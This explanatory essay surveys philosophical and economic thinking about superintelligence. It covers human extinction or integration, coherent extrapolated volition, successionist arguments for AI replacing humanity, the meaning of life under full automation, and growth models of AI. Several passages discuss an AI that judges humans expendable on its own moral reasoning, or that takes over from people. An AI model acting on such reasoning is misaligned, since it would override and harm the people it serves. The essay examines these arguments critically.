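If a superintelligence did find the moral truth and follow it, whether people liked the result would depend on what that truth is. On Kant's view, the machine would have to respect human beings as rational agents. But if the right thing to do is to create as much happiness as possible, the machine might conclude that the energy it takes to keep one person alive would support many happier minds of another kind. Humans have usually put what they considered more important ahead of the interests of cattle, and some had moral theories to justify this. *Epistle to the Successor* tries to prepare for such a machine. It is an open letter to future AI systems, offering reasons to spare humanity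 that do not assume humans are special. Its writers hope the letter will enter those systems' training data, though they concede that the project is probably quixotic.

### Extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration

Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for people if AI goes far beyond the human level. They might become extinct. They might live in isolation from the machines, perhaps with one side in a virtual world. They might share a world with the machines as inferiors, or integrate, which means becoming superintelligent themselves.

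He thinks many people would find isolation unattractive because it would cut them off from progress elsewhere. It may not be safe either, since it would last only as long as the machines chose to respect it. Ginevra Davis writes in *The Silicon Man* (Arena Magazine, March 2026) that in 2012 the entrepreneur Elon Musk told Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind that a colony on Mars could carry on civilisation if disaster struck the Earth. Hassabis replied that a superintelligence bent on destroying humanity could follow people to Mars.

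If humans were inferior to the machines, their lives could range from slavery to something like a comfortable retirement. The machines might even care about human happiness above everything else. Chalmers would still much prefer to be their peer, since he thinks inferiority threatens to make human lives much less significant. He also doubts that humans and machines could easily share a world if the machines thought enormously faster.

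That leaves integration, which Chalmers favours. People might improve their brains piece by piece, or scan them and run the result on a computer, a process called uploading. He expects that to keep up with the machines, they would probably have to give up their biological brains eventually. It is unclear whether they would survive the change. Chalmers points out that a perfect twin would have all his conscious states, but anyone who killed him and spared the twin would still have killed him. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* concludes that nobody could upload himself, because a person cannot be in two places at once. This is a good objection to the idea that making a copy lets the original survive, but it has less force against gradual replacement of the brain, which never produces a second person.

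Integration might not preserve human ends either. An upload would probably start with the values of the person it came from. Chalmers counts this as an advantage, since people at least understand the faults in human values. But after a thousand years of improvements to its mind, the upload might care about things that person would have found pointless or repellent.

### What people would want if they knew more

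A superintelligence that tried to serve people would still have to work out what they want. Simply obeying them is risky, because people often ask for things they later regret. As Chalmers notes, a machine told to fulfil human values might do so by changing those values. The Controllers in *Brave New World* do roughly this. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, suggested that a machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It should then act on the wishes that people would share. He called this coherent extrapolated volition.

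The idea is easy to apply in simple cases. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix his tonic with petrol, which he takes for gin. He would not want the drink if he knew what was in the bottle, so a helpful machine would stop him, and it would not need a deep theory of value to do so. The approach also appeals to people who doubt that there are any moral truths, since the machine does not have to find one.

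Most hard choices, unlike the one about the petrol, can't be settled just by supplying missing facts. A musician torn between her career and caring for her father may know all the relevant facts and still not know what she wants most. To extrapolate her wishes, the machine has to work out where further reflection would take her, and that could depend on how she went about it. If she spent a year working in a hospice and then a year on tour, she might end up with different priorities than if she had done the same things in the opposite order. Either way she would be better informed than she is now, and she would probably say that she had gone about it the right way. Her approval wouldn't show that she was right, because brainwashed people also tend to approve of the process that changed them.

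Asking the musician how she would like to reflect raises the same problem again, because she may be torn about that as well, or may choose badly. The machine could use the method she would choose if she were wiser, but it would first need a method for working out what that choice would be. If there is no moral truth, nothing outside these possible versions of her can show which of them is right.

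Most sensible methods may give similar answers. Nearly every better-informed version of nearly everyone would presumably want children not to starve, and very few would want the world turned into paperclips. A machine could accomplish a great deal by acting only on wishes like these. The methods are more likely to give different answers to questions that a singularity would make pressing, such as whether people should merge with machines or how many new minds to create. The designer's choice of method would then settle some of these questions, perhaps without the designer realising it.

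### The case for welcoming successors

Successionists believe it would be acceptable or even desirable for AI to replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec took this view in *Mind Children* (1988). He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, since people would build them and human culture would shape them, and he expected them to take over much as grown children do. In *Robot* (1999) he advised people to give these children every advantage and to bow out when humans could no longer contribute.

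The British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism and machine intelligence as a single process that uses people to build itself, and wrote in "Meltdown" (1994) that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". He later attacked the orthogonality thesis, arguing that an intelligence devoted to improving itself would beat one with any other goal, so competition would weed out the paperclip makers. He might be right about which would win, but winning would not make its goal worth having. Accelerationism, a broader movement that owes a good deal to Land, starts by denying that humans are exceptional. Lê, a writer quoted in Mind Matters (2026), stresses that everyone dies and that none of our values will truly survive, but even if that is true, it seems a poor reason to hasten the outcome.

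Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is more optimistic. His talk abstract *The future of AI* says that one can view AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", and that in this case people should embrace it. But an inevitable step could still be bad, and it is not obvious that this one is inevitable. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a better argument from another of his talks, that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. This is a serious point if those systems have interests of their own, though people could also respect it by not building minds that someone would have to subjugate.

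Davis's essay takes its theme from Musk, who wrote in 2014 that he hoped humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and loads the main system, after which it is no longer needed. Davis finds some wonder in the idea that humanity plays a small but essential part in a cosmic process. She writes in Arena Magazine that people act as bootloaders for one another all the time, and gives the example of immigrants who came to Ellis Island. The comparison is humane, but those immigrants chose to make the journey.

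She also thinks that people probably cannot ensure that superintelligence goes well for them, because by definition it will act in ways they cannot conceive. This does not follow. A chess player who cannot guess a program's next move can still be confident that it will play to win, because its programmers gave it that goal. Musk seems to have grown fonder of his metaphor. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (Torres 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). Many readers thought he favoured replacing humanity, although the post does not say that people would have to disappear.

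The most careful argument for welcoming successors appeals to impartial value. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, presented a version in September 2025 at a New York symposium on building a "worthy successor" to humanity. Sigal Samuel attended and describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness and asked whether it was the best carrier. If conscious experience is what makes a life valuable, it should not matter whether a brain or a computer has it. AI might spread consciousness much further than people can, and enjoy kinds of bliss that people cannot imagine. Anyone who wants the universe to contain as much value as possible should then prefer the AI. Chalmers had allowed for a similar view in 2010. He thought that replacing humans wholesale would plausibly be bad from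 a human standpoint, but might be objectively good if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity.

The premise that value does not depend on species is hard to fault, and anyone who minds about the suffering of an octopus has more or less accepted it. But wanting more good lives does not commit anyone to giving up the existing ones. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so AI systems that filled it with happy minds but left the solar system to humans would give up at most one star in 100 billion. Even someone who cared only about total value would have little to gain from human extinction, and the argument would support it only if humans somehow prevented the rest of the galaxy from being filled.

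Some people who look forward to life after humanity reject the successionist label. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to be transformed versions of existing humans and would oppose a takeover by unrelated machines. Their plan is a form of Chalmers's integration, though Torres still regards it as extinction.

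### Unconscious heirs, loyalty and consent

AI successors might have no conscious experience. They could then build a magnificent civilisation that nobody enjoyed, which would be a catastrophe by Faggella's own standard. Chalmers argues that machines can be conscious. In his thought experiment, a surgeon replaces a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The patient behaves normally throughout and says that nothing has changed. If the wholly artificial brain at the end were unconscious, then either consciousness vanished with the replacement of one tiny part, or it faded slowly while the patient kept insisting that everything was as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds both possibilities too implausible and concludes that consciousness would remain.

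The argument is persuasive for machines that copy the organisation of a human brain, though philosophers who think that consciousness is essentially biological would resist it. It leaves open whether machines that work differently would be conscious. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that current AI systems have nothing resembling them. He also worries that the successors might work together more like a hive mind than a nation of individuals. In his view, almost any goal, even making paperclips, would give them a use for physics, but perhaps not for music. One researcher at the symposium told Samuel that the human spirit would live on in AI because it had learned from human text, but a library also preserves human writing without experiencing anything.

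Others reply that people may favour their own kind even if the successors would have splendid lives. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* prefers a future for our actual descendants, even if it contains less value by some objective measure. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* goes further, arguing that you may have goals "just because you have them", without justifying them to anyone. A commenter there asked whether the founders of AI companies might then ignore the essay and protect their own goals. They might if loyalty permitted everything, but most people put limits on it. Parents may spend their money on their own children, but they may not take another family's house. This limited loyalty is enough to justify refusing to hand over the world, and it need not involve contempt for other minds. The Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for resisting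 a takeover by digital minds, but refusing to be displaced is much easier to defend than claiming that those minds would not matter.

Jan Kulveit suggests another reason for suspicion in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could escape human control, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Successionism relieves this tension by presenting a possible disaster as an achievement. This might explain why the idea spreads in AI companies, but a comforting idea can be true, and the belief that humans are irreplaceable is comforting too.

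Nobody has asked the rest of humanity for permission to let AI replace it. A successionist could reply that no generation agrees to its successors, and that the digital minds who would never exist if people refused cannot be asked either. But children can normally live without displacing their parents, and existing people have a claim not to be killed or pushed aside that merely possible people do not have. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats an estimate by the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier that few people want AI to take over, but that they occupy "stations of great influence". They could act on the idea without persuading anyone else. After the New York symposium, a biologist told Samuel that AI should direct the merger of humans and machines, and that only a select group of people would make it through. Samuel wrote in Vox that she presumed he meant people like those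 at the symposium.

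## Arguments about purpose when nothing needs doing

Suppose no successor displaces anyone, and AI systems keep people healthy and comfortable, do what they ask, and do every job better than a person could. Lederman's *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* quotes Bill Gates, who fears what would follow if people solved problems like hunger and disease: "What purpose would humans have then?"

Most human ends would keep their worth. If a father wants his daughter to recover from an illness, her recovery is just as good if a machine cures her. Redundancy threatens only ends that include a person's own effort, such as nursing her himself. Sharpe's undergraduate thesis *Challenging Utopia* (2023) distinguishes a task's "product value", which lies in its outcome, from its "process value", which lies in doing it. Taking out the rubbish has only product value for most people, building a sandcastle has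 only process value, and cooking has both for anyone who enjoys it. If a machine cooks better than people do, they lose the practical reason to cook but can still enjoy it.

Enjoyment of an activity may depend on having a practical reason to do it. Many cooks like cooking partly because somebody is hungry. Arena Magazine reports that Bostrom examines the activities people call valuable in themselves and finds that much of their appeal comes from being useful.

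### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom divides redundancy into two stages. Under *shallow redundancy*, machines do almost all paid work, but people still have practical reasons to make an effort outside work. They have to exercise to get fit, for example, and study to learn Greek. A few jobs might survive because customers insist on a human being. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), his examples are priests, politicians and prostitutes. Bostrom considers this stage a relatively superficial problem. He thinks a culture of leisure could solve it by teaching people to enjoy the arts, nature, sport and conversation.

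*Deep redundancy* comes with post-instrumentality, when people no longer need to make an effort even for leisure or self-improvement, because those have shortcuts too. Machines could edit a person's brain so that they knew Greek, and a garden would look better if its owner left the work to machines. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. People have always had to earn the rent and brush their teeth, and he wonders what would give their lives structure if they didn't.

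The second stage should come later than the first. To install Greek directly, a machine would have to read perhaps trillions of connections between brain cells, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging other knowledge or altering the person's character. Bostrom tells Bi that this would probably take a mature superintelligence, and that until then the best way to learn is still to read, think and talk. An intelligence explosion could shorten the interval between the stages, but the interval would still matter to anyone planning an education now.

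### Raising a child

Under shallow redundancy, a mother with a seven-year-old son has lost her job, and with it any pride in supporting him through her work. But she has more time for him, and he needs it. If she doesn't teach him to swim or sit up with him when he is ill, he will be worse off.

Under deep redundancy, an AI nanny would teach a boy better than his mother can and would never be too tired to comfort him. Whenever she read him a bedtime story herself, he would miss a better reading from the nanny. In a passage quoted by The Independent, Bostrom says that you might then be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting".

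That conclusion assumes the nanny could supply everything that is good for the boy. Bostrom seems to doubt this when he talks to Bi. He says that continuing a relationship between two particular people has value, which would be lost if a robot replaced one of them, even if nobody could tell the difference. If it is good for the boy that his own mother reads to him, the nanny cannot provide that good, however well it reads. Similarly, a machine could draw a better horse than a child can, but parents value their child's drawing because their child made it for them.

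The mother would still matter to her son, though he would no longer depend on her for his safety or education. But a boy who had spent nearly all his time with the nanny might prefer it to her, so she would first have to spend enough time with him to build a relationship. Bostrom also points out that parenting could fill only a small part of a very long life.

### What Bostrom thinks would survive

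Bostrom offers five kinds of value that a solved world could still contain. One is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress. Another is what he calls experience texture, where the pleasure comes with something worth attending to, such as beauty or a difficult truth. People could also do things for their own sake or give themselves artificial purposes. A golfer, for example, adopts the pointless goal of getting a ball into eighteen holes, and makes using a club part of the goal so that she can't achieve it by asking a machine to do it for her.

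The fifth kind comes from other people and from culture, and Bostrom thinks it would supply most of the purposes that were not simply invented. He gave Clearer Thinking an example involving two people, A and B. A wants B to get what B wants, and B wants A to do a certain thing personally. A then has a real reason to do it, and no machine can do it instead. He admits that the example is a bit hokey, but more natural versions are common. A bride who asks her brother for a speech would be disappointed to learn that he had an AI write it. Some traditions also continue only if people perform the rituals themselves.

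Bostrom adds that there may be "quiet values" that people rarely notice now because more urgent needs come first. Honouring one's ancestors, for example, seems a minor matter while children are starving, but it could reasonably take up more of a person's attention if nobody were.

These lives would still be deficient according to some theories of meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a life gains meaning by producing something good, true or beautiful, and under deep redundancy the machines would produce it. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good, which people in his utopia could do better than anyone can today. Hammerton complains in his review that Bostrom does not defend this view against its rivals, or say how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning. The complaint is fair, and without an answer nobody can say whether Bostrom's utopians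 would be better off overall than a happy and useful person living now.

### Suits and the life of play

The philosopher Bernard Suits had reached a similar place in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero is the insect in Aesop's fable that plays all summer and stores no food. Suits called playing a game "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Danaher (2017), in *Building a Post-work Utopia*, sets out the three parts of his definition:

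- The *prelusory goal* is a result that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as being past a line on a running track.
- The *constitutive rules* forbid the easiest ways of getting that result. Runners may not cut across the grass.
- The *lusory attitude* is the players' acceptance of those rules because they make the game possible.

The definition covers crosswords and model-building as well as sport. It also explains why Suits thought an ideal life would consist of play. If machines supplied everything people needed, someone who built a house by hand would be choosing a slow way to get what she could have just by asking, so she would be playing a game of carpentry. A scientist who refused to look up a known answer would also be playing a game.

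Danaher draws on Thomas Hurka to explain what might be good about a life of playing games. Hurka thinks that achievement is more valuable when it involves more obstacles and complicated steps, and a good game can have as many of these as the players want. Games also fit Aristotle's idea that the best activities are worth doing for the process rather than the result. The result of a game has no importance of its own, so it cannot matter more than the play, whereas a philosopher may care more about the answer than about the thinking.

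Hurka himself doubts that games are enough, because a surgeon who completes a hard operation has overcome obstacles, as a chess champion has, but has also saved someone's life. Suits was uneasy too. His Grasshopper imagines that many people in utopia would not want to live if they thought they were only playing, and would persuade themselves that their carpentry and science were really needed. Christopher Yorke has objected that the utopia of games is not intelligible enough to motivate anyone. It is hard to imagine a whole society that only plays, though easier to imagine a retired person who does.

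### Danaher's two utopias

In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) welcomes the end of paid work because he thinks such work is bad for most people most of the time, even when they enjoy it. But he fears that in the rest of life machines will block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, monopolise attention, manipulate people and turn them into passive recipients of benefits. In FUTURES Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?* he mentions the film *WALL-E*, in which people float in chairs while robots feed and entertain them. His main complaint is that automation cuts the link between what a person does and what happens in the world. In basic research, for example, machine-learning systems already make discoveries in ways the scientists running them don't fully understand.

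One remedy is a cyborg utopia, in which people combine with machines so they can keep making a difference. This might mean brain implants, or only a very close reliance on a device. Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist, has an antenna fixed to his skull that turns colours into vibrations, and he regards it as part of his body. Danaher takes the idea of a cyborg utopia seriously but thinks its practical and ethical risks make it less attractive than it first appears. Chalmers's difficulty about integration also applies, since people might eventually have to give up their biological brains to keep up with the machines.

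Danaher therefore prefers a virtual utopia, in which people stop competing with machines over practical matters and live mainly in worlds that the machines sustain. He uses "virtual" to mean much more than headsets. In *Virtual Reality and the Meaning of Life*, he counts the sports field and the stage as virtual arenas, so his utopia could include a football league played on real grass. He also argues that people have always lived partly in shared fictions such as money.

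He gives several reasons for thinking that such lives could be meaningful. People in virtual worlds can make real friends and comfort them when they are in trouble. They can acquire skills that meet an objective standard, and their performances can be beautiful. There could also be many virtual worlds. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "meta-utopia", a framework in which people set up different kinds of communities and leave those they dislike. This would be easier in virtual worlds than on Earth, where land is scarce, because simulated land takes few resources to create.

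Danaher also argues that new kinds of virtual life are nothing to worry about, since people already find meaning in imaginary things. This is less convincing, and he warns against pushing it too far. Today's shared fictions are tied to physical needs, unlike the ones in his utopia. Someone without money can go hungry, even though money may exist only because people agree that it does.

### The experience machine

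Nozick also devised the best-known test of whether simulated achievement is enough. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she was floating in a tank. She would choose the experiences in advance and forget that she was in the machine. In a passage that The American Conservative reprints, he asks what can matter to people apart from "how our lives feel from the inside", and says that a few moments of distress before plugging in should not put anyone off.

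Nozick expected people to refuse the machine, and concluded that they want to be a certain kind of person, to be in contact with reality, and to do things rather than merely have the experience of doing them. Sharpe quotes his remark that the most disturbing thing about the machine is its "living of our lives for us".

This objection counts heavily against a utopia of pleasant illusions, but much less against Danaher's. The woman in the tank has not written a novel, whereas someone who wins a game of chess on a screen has really won it, by her own skill against a real opponent, and knows that it is a game. Readers might also refuse the machine for reasons other than valuing reality, such as reluctance to abandon the life they already have.

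*Book Review*, Scott Alexander's essay on *Deep Utopia*, describes a harder case, in which a bored utopian spends a century as Napoleon with little or no memory of any other life. He makes his own decisions and may win through real ability, so the machine is not living his life for him. But he is wrong about nearly everything he cares about. The simulated soldiers whose loyalty he treasures feel nothing for him if they have no experiences, and if they do have experiences, he is getting real people killed for his amusement. The simulation is more defensible if the other players are volunteers who know what they have agreed to, because it is then a game again.

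### A world that always gives way

In a 2026 argument about private simulations, Holly Elmore, a critic of AI research, recounts that an engineer at an AI company told her everyone would eventually have a personal simulated world, filled with copies of people they knew, and that the copies would want whatever the user wanted. She argues that someone who lived entirely in such a world might in the end have no thoughts about anything.

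René Descartes imagined that a demon might be feeding him false experiences of his room and his fire. The usual worry is that he would be completely deceived. Some philosophers, among them James Conant, reply that a mind the demon had just created, which had no contact with anything else, would not even be deceived, because it could not think about fires and so could not falsely believe that there was one.

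Two theories of mind would support that reply. For Robert Brandom, to have a belief is to take on a commitment in a social practice of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who says that a shirt is olive is committed to its being green, and others can correct her if she then calls it red. For John McDowell, thoughts are about the world because the thinker can perceive it and act in it with some success, as even a frog does when it catches flies. A world in which everything changes to suit the user seems to meet neither condition, because its characters never hold her to anything she has said and she never has to cope with anything in it. Eventually, she would be in much the same position as the demon's victim.

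Both theories imply that two identical brains could differ in whether they have thoughts at all, so anyone who thinks a brain's internal activity determines its thoughts will reject them. As an alternative, Chalmers has argued that a simulated world is a real environment made of information, so the user's thoughts would be about virtual fires and would often be true. If he is right, the demon's victim has thoughts too, and philosophers who want to answer the sceptic need a different argument.

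Even on McDowell's view, a person who moved into the simulation as an adult might keep a "tenuous foothold" through memory, but someone created inside it would not. Feelings that are not about anything, if any exist, might also continue.

The conclusion seems unlikely to describe anyone's actual future, because it depends on both a disputed theory of the mind and a world that never resists its inhabitants. It does not apply to people who visit such worlds and come home, or to Danaher's virtual utopia, where opponents and rules get in the player's way. But a person whom nobody ever contradicts will probably get worse at thinking, and this milder worry does not depend on any theory of the mind.

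### Being needed

The remaining objection is that people want to be of use to one another. Agatonović (2025), replying to Bostrom, argues that meaning and value in human life are intrinsically tied to work, which has traditionally been a means of self-realisation. Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog, whom Danaher discusses, list four goods that people get from work besides money: mastery, community, status and social contribution. Games and clubs can supply the first three, but social contribution is harder to replace because it requires that other people would otherwise go without.

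AI may also replace some of what friends do for each other. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, said a friend told him she would still rather talk to him about her problems than to an AI, but that she didn't feel that way about all her friends. He found this a little frightening.

People would lose something real if they were no longer needed, but preventing that loss seems hard to justify. A nurse is needed only because people are ill, and a good nurse would not keep her patients ill to stay needed. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a less drastic proposal, favouring "tool AI" that helps people solve particular problems over systems that make decisions for them. This would leave people more to do, and the danger of losing control of AI is a separate reason to prefer it. But if tools were slower than autonomous systems at finding cures,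 patients would stay ill longer so that other people could keep their sense of purpose.

In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (a eucatastrophe is a sudden turn that averts disaster), Chapman (2026) thinks the fear of losing meaning is exaggerated. He says that work is meaningful only for a minority, and that many other people enjoy the company at work but not the tasks. They could keep the company in something like a much improved village. He doubts that much meaning would disappear, since particular meanings fade all the time and new ones replace them. He thinks people mistakenly look for meaning in an imagined future or some higher realm, when it exists only in what they are doing now. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) makes the more guarded claim that leisure does not guarantee a meaningful life, "but neither does economic necessity".

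Chapman is persuasive about jobs, which belong to shallow redundancy. His evidence that new meanings always replace old ones is weaker for deep redundancy, because it comes from a world in which people have always needed one another. But people can be wanted without being needed. Nobody at a wedding needs the bride's old schoolfriend, yet the bride would mind if she stayed away. Much of what people value in being useful may be the sign that they are wanted, and machines that make their help unnecessary do not make them unwelcome.

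### Chosen difficulty and real danger

An arbitrary starting point does not make everything that follows arbitrary. A person can be wanted by others and still feel that her projects are arbitrary, just as golf could have had seventeen holes and been no worse. But no one has a deep reason to speak Portuguese rather than Polish, and a poem in Portuguese can still be good or bad, and its author can have excellent reasons for changing a word. People can find similar reasons in traditions they did not invent. This would not satisfy someone who needs a purpose independent of every human choice, although she might struggle to name such a purpose even today.

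Scott Alexander raises more practical doubts in *Book Review*. He thinks weightlifting is exciting because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from a lifter's genes and programme exactly what she would lift in two years, a contest would only show who had missed a session. Robot bodies would make this worse, because the owner of the best body would win. Players could set strict rules about equipment, as they do now, but Alexander expects endless argument over what counts as an unfair advantage. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that winning would at least remain a positional good.

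Other people want danger. A climber may feel that Everest doesn't count if a machine will catch her when she falls. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls can die, the one idea in the book that Alexander liked without reservation. Alexander asks what should happen if a climber lies dying in a crevasse and shouts that she has changed her mind. She might have agreed on a safe word before the climb, but then the danger would not be quite real, and some climbers would want a zone with no safe word. Somebody would have to decide whether to allow that. Alexander suggests that politics could therefore be a source of meaning in utopia, provided that people did not hand such decisions to the machines as well.

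## Economic models of plenty and who receives it

Arguments about purpose in a solved world assume that goods are already plentiful. Economists have tried to work out how machines could produce that plenty and who would receive it. They model what would happen if machines did more and more of the work, but their answers depend heavily on a few assumptions that are hard to check.

### Why slow tasks limit output

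An ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet average income in the United States has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year, its usual pace since 1870. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the economist Charles Jones explains this by "weak links". A single brittle seal was enough to destroy the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and in the same way a complicated process can go no faster than the part that is hardest to speed up.

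Jones had earlier built this idea into a model of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones). The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks. People do each task until it is automated, and then machines do it. Total output depends on how much of each task gets done and on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10 per cent rise in a task's relative price reduces its relative use by only about 5 per cent, because buyers cannot easily replace it with other tasks.

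With n equally important tasks, the formula is:

Y = [(X₁^ρ + X₂^ρ + … + Xₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, each X is the amount done of one task, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes:

Y = n / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + … + 1/Xₙ)

If there are ten tasks, each with its own worker producing one unit, output is 10/10, or 1. The denominator is the sum of ten fractions, each equal to 1 divided by the quantity of one task produced. If machines supply nine of the tasks without limit, those nine fractions shrink to zero, but the tenth worker still produces one unit, so output rises to 10/1, or 10. Unlimited supply of 90 per cent of the tasks therefore raises output at most tenfold. If machines do 99 of a hundred tasks, output can rise at most a hundredfold, and the limit disappears only when machines do every task.

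These figures assume that labour in each remaining task stays fixed. Aghion and colleagues instead let displaced workers move into those tasks. If all ten workers do the tenth task, they produce ten units of it and the ceiling rises from 10 to 100. In the example with a hundred tasks, it rises from 100 to 10,000. That is much more hopeful, but it requires the displaced workers to learn the one task that nobody has automated.

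The elasticity matters at least as much. With labour in the remaining tasks fixed, the highest possible output, as a multiple of the starting level, is (1 − share automated)^(−σ/(1 − σ)):

| Share of tasks in unlimited supply | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 2 | 16 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 100 | 100 million |

Conversable Economist reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 per cent. The formula gives the same result when the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.2. At 0.5, output would double. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* and note that published estimates run from below one to above one. At one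 or above, output has no ceiling. A confident forecast that weak links, the inputs AI does not replace, will hold growth down therefore depends partly on an elasticity whose value economists have not established.

### When growth explodes

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In the milder kind, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. This can happen once machines do every task in producing goods, if technology also keeps improving, because machines can then build more machines without human labor. In the more extreme kind, output becomes infinite by a particular date. This can happen if machines also do all the research and each discovery makes later discoveries easier.

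The simplest form of the second case is the equation dA/dt = A^(1+φ), where A is the level of technology and φ measures how much past discoveries help with new ones. If φ is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. If φ is zero, technology grows at a steady rate, and if φ is negative, the growth rate falls. Nothing physical can become infinite, so in the explosive case growth would be enormous until something outside the equation stopped it.

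Evidence on past research suggests that innovation has been getting harder, which Aghion and colleagues think is consistent with low values of φ. AI could help if this is because human researchers have too much to learn before they can contribute, but it would help less if the easy discoveries are running out. They compare the second case to fishing, where a better fisherman "would not change what is in the pond".

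Physical limits could also keep an intelligence explosion from causing an explosion in goods. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics cap the efficiency of any engine that runs on heat. If building a house requires physical tasks that even a superintelligence can speed up only a little, the supply of houses will stay limited no matter how much thinking is available. A superintelligence might invent better ways of doing those tasks, but the model cannot predict how much better they would be.

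Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that 87 per cent of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used. In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if automation continues in its historical pattern, but incomes become infinite around 2060 if the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call heroic.

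Critics think the slower simulation leaves out what is new about AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that innovations in the simulation improve all tasks, whereas firms would have strong incentives to aim research at the bottlenecks. He also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, against 13 per cent in the fastest case that Jones considers. Coey's first point is a well-founded objection to any model in which no one works to remove bottlenecks, since inventors can earn the most there, but it does not apply to bottlenecks that exist because of physics.

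Coey (2025) argues that AI could transform large parts of the economy and greatly raise living standards while total growth stagnated. There is a precedent in farming, which became so productive that it shrank to a small part of the economy and people in rich countries now rarely go hungry.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus built a model in which growth takes off if information can readily substitute for ordinary inputs. He compared the model's predictions with economic data and concluded that the singularity was not near.

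The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* describes two of the tests. Productivity growth should speed up as a singularity approaches, but it was slowing down. The share of income going to owners of capital should also rise towards 100 per cent. A commenter counted seven tests, of which five failed and two pointed to a singularity more than a century away.

Nordhaus published a final version in 2021, before ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have rerun the full set since. Jones (2026) gives some newer relevant figures in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from February 2026. Information technology's share of US value added stayed at a few per cent from 1985 to 2025. Computers spread everywhere over those years, but their prices fell so quickly that spending on them grew barely faster than the rest of the economy.

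The tests would work best if a singularity approached gradually. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year until people do almost nothing. The capital share still settles at about a third, so anyone waiting for it to reach 90 per cent might wait until machines had taken over the last few tasks.

### Wages before and after full automation

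In that simulation, workers keep about two-thirds of national income because machine-made goods become cheap while the few tasks left to people remain essential and expensive. But if machines take over tasks too quickly, capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what happens when automation is complete. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all the work people do.) They rank tasks by how complex they are to automate and assume that machines take over more complex ones over time. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which of two effects is stronger. Automation lowers wages by leaving more workers to compete for fewer tasks, while investment in machines raises them by making the remaining human tasks more valuable.

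In their business-as-usual scenario, output grows at about 2 per cent a year and wages rise with it. If there is a limit to how complex human work can be, and machines reach it in 20 years, wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If machines reach that limit in five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, automation surges and then progresses slowly. Wages collapse there too, but recover once investment catches up.

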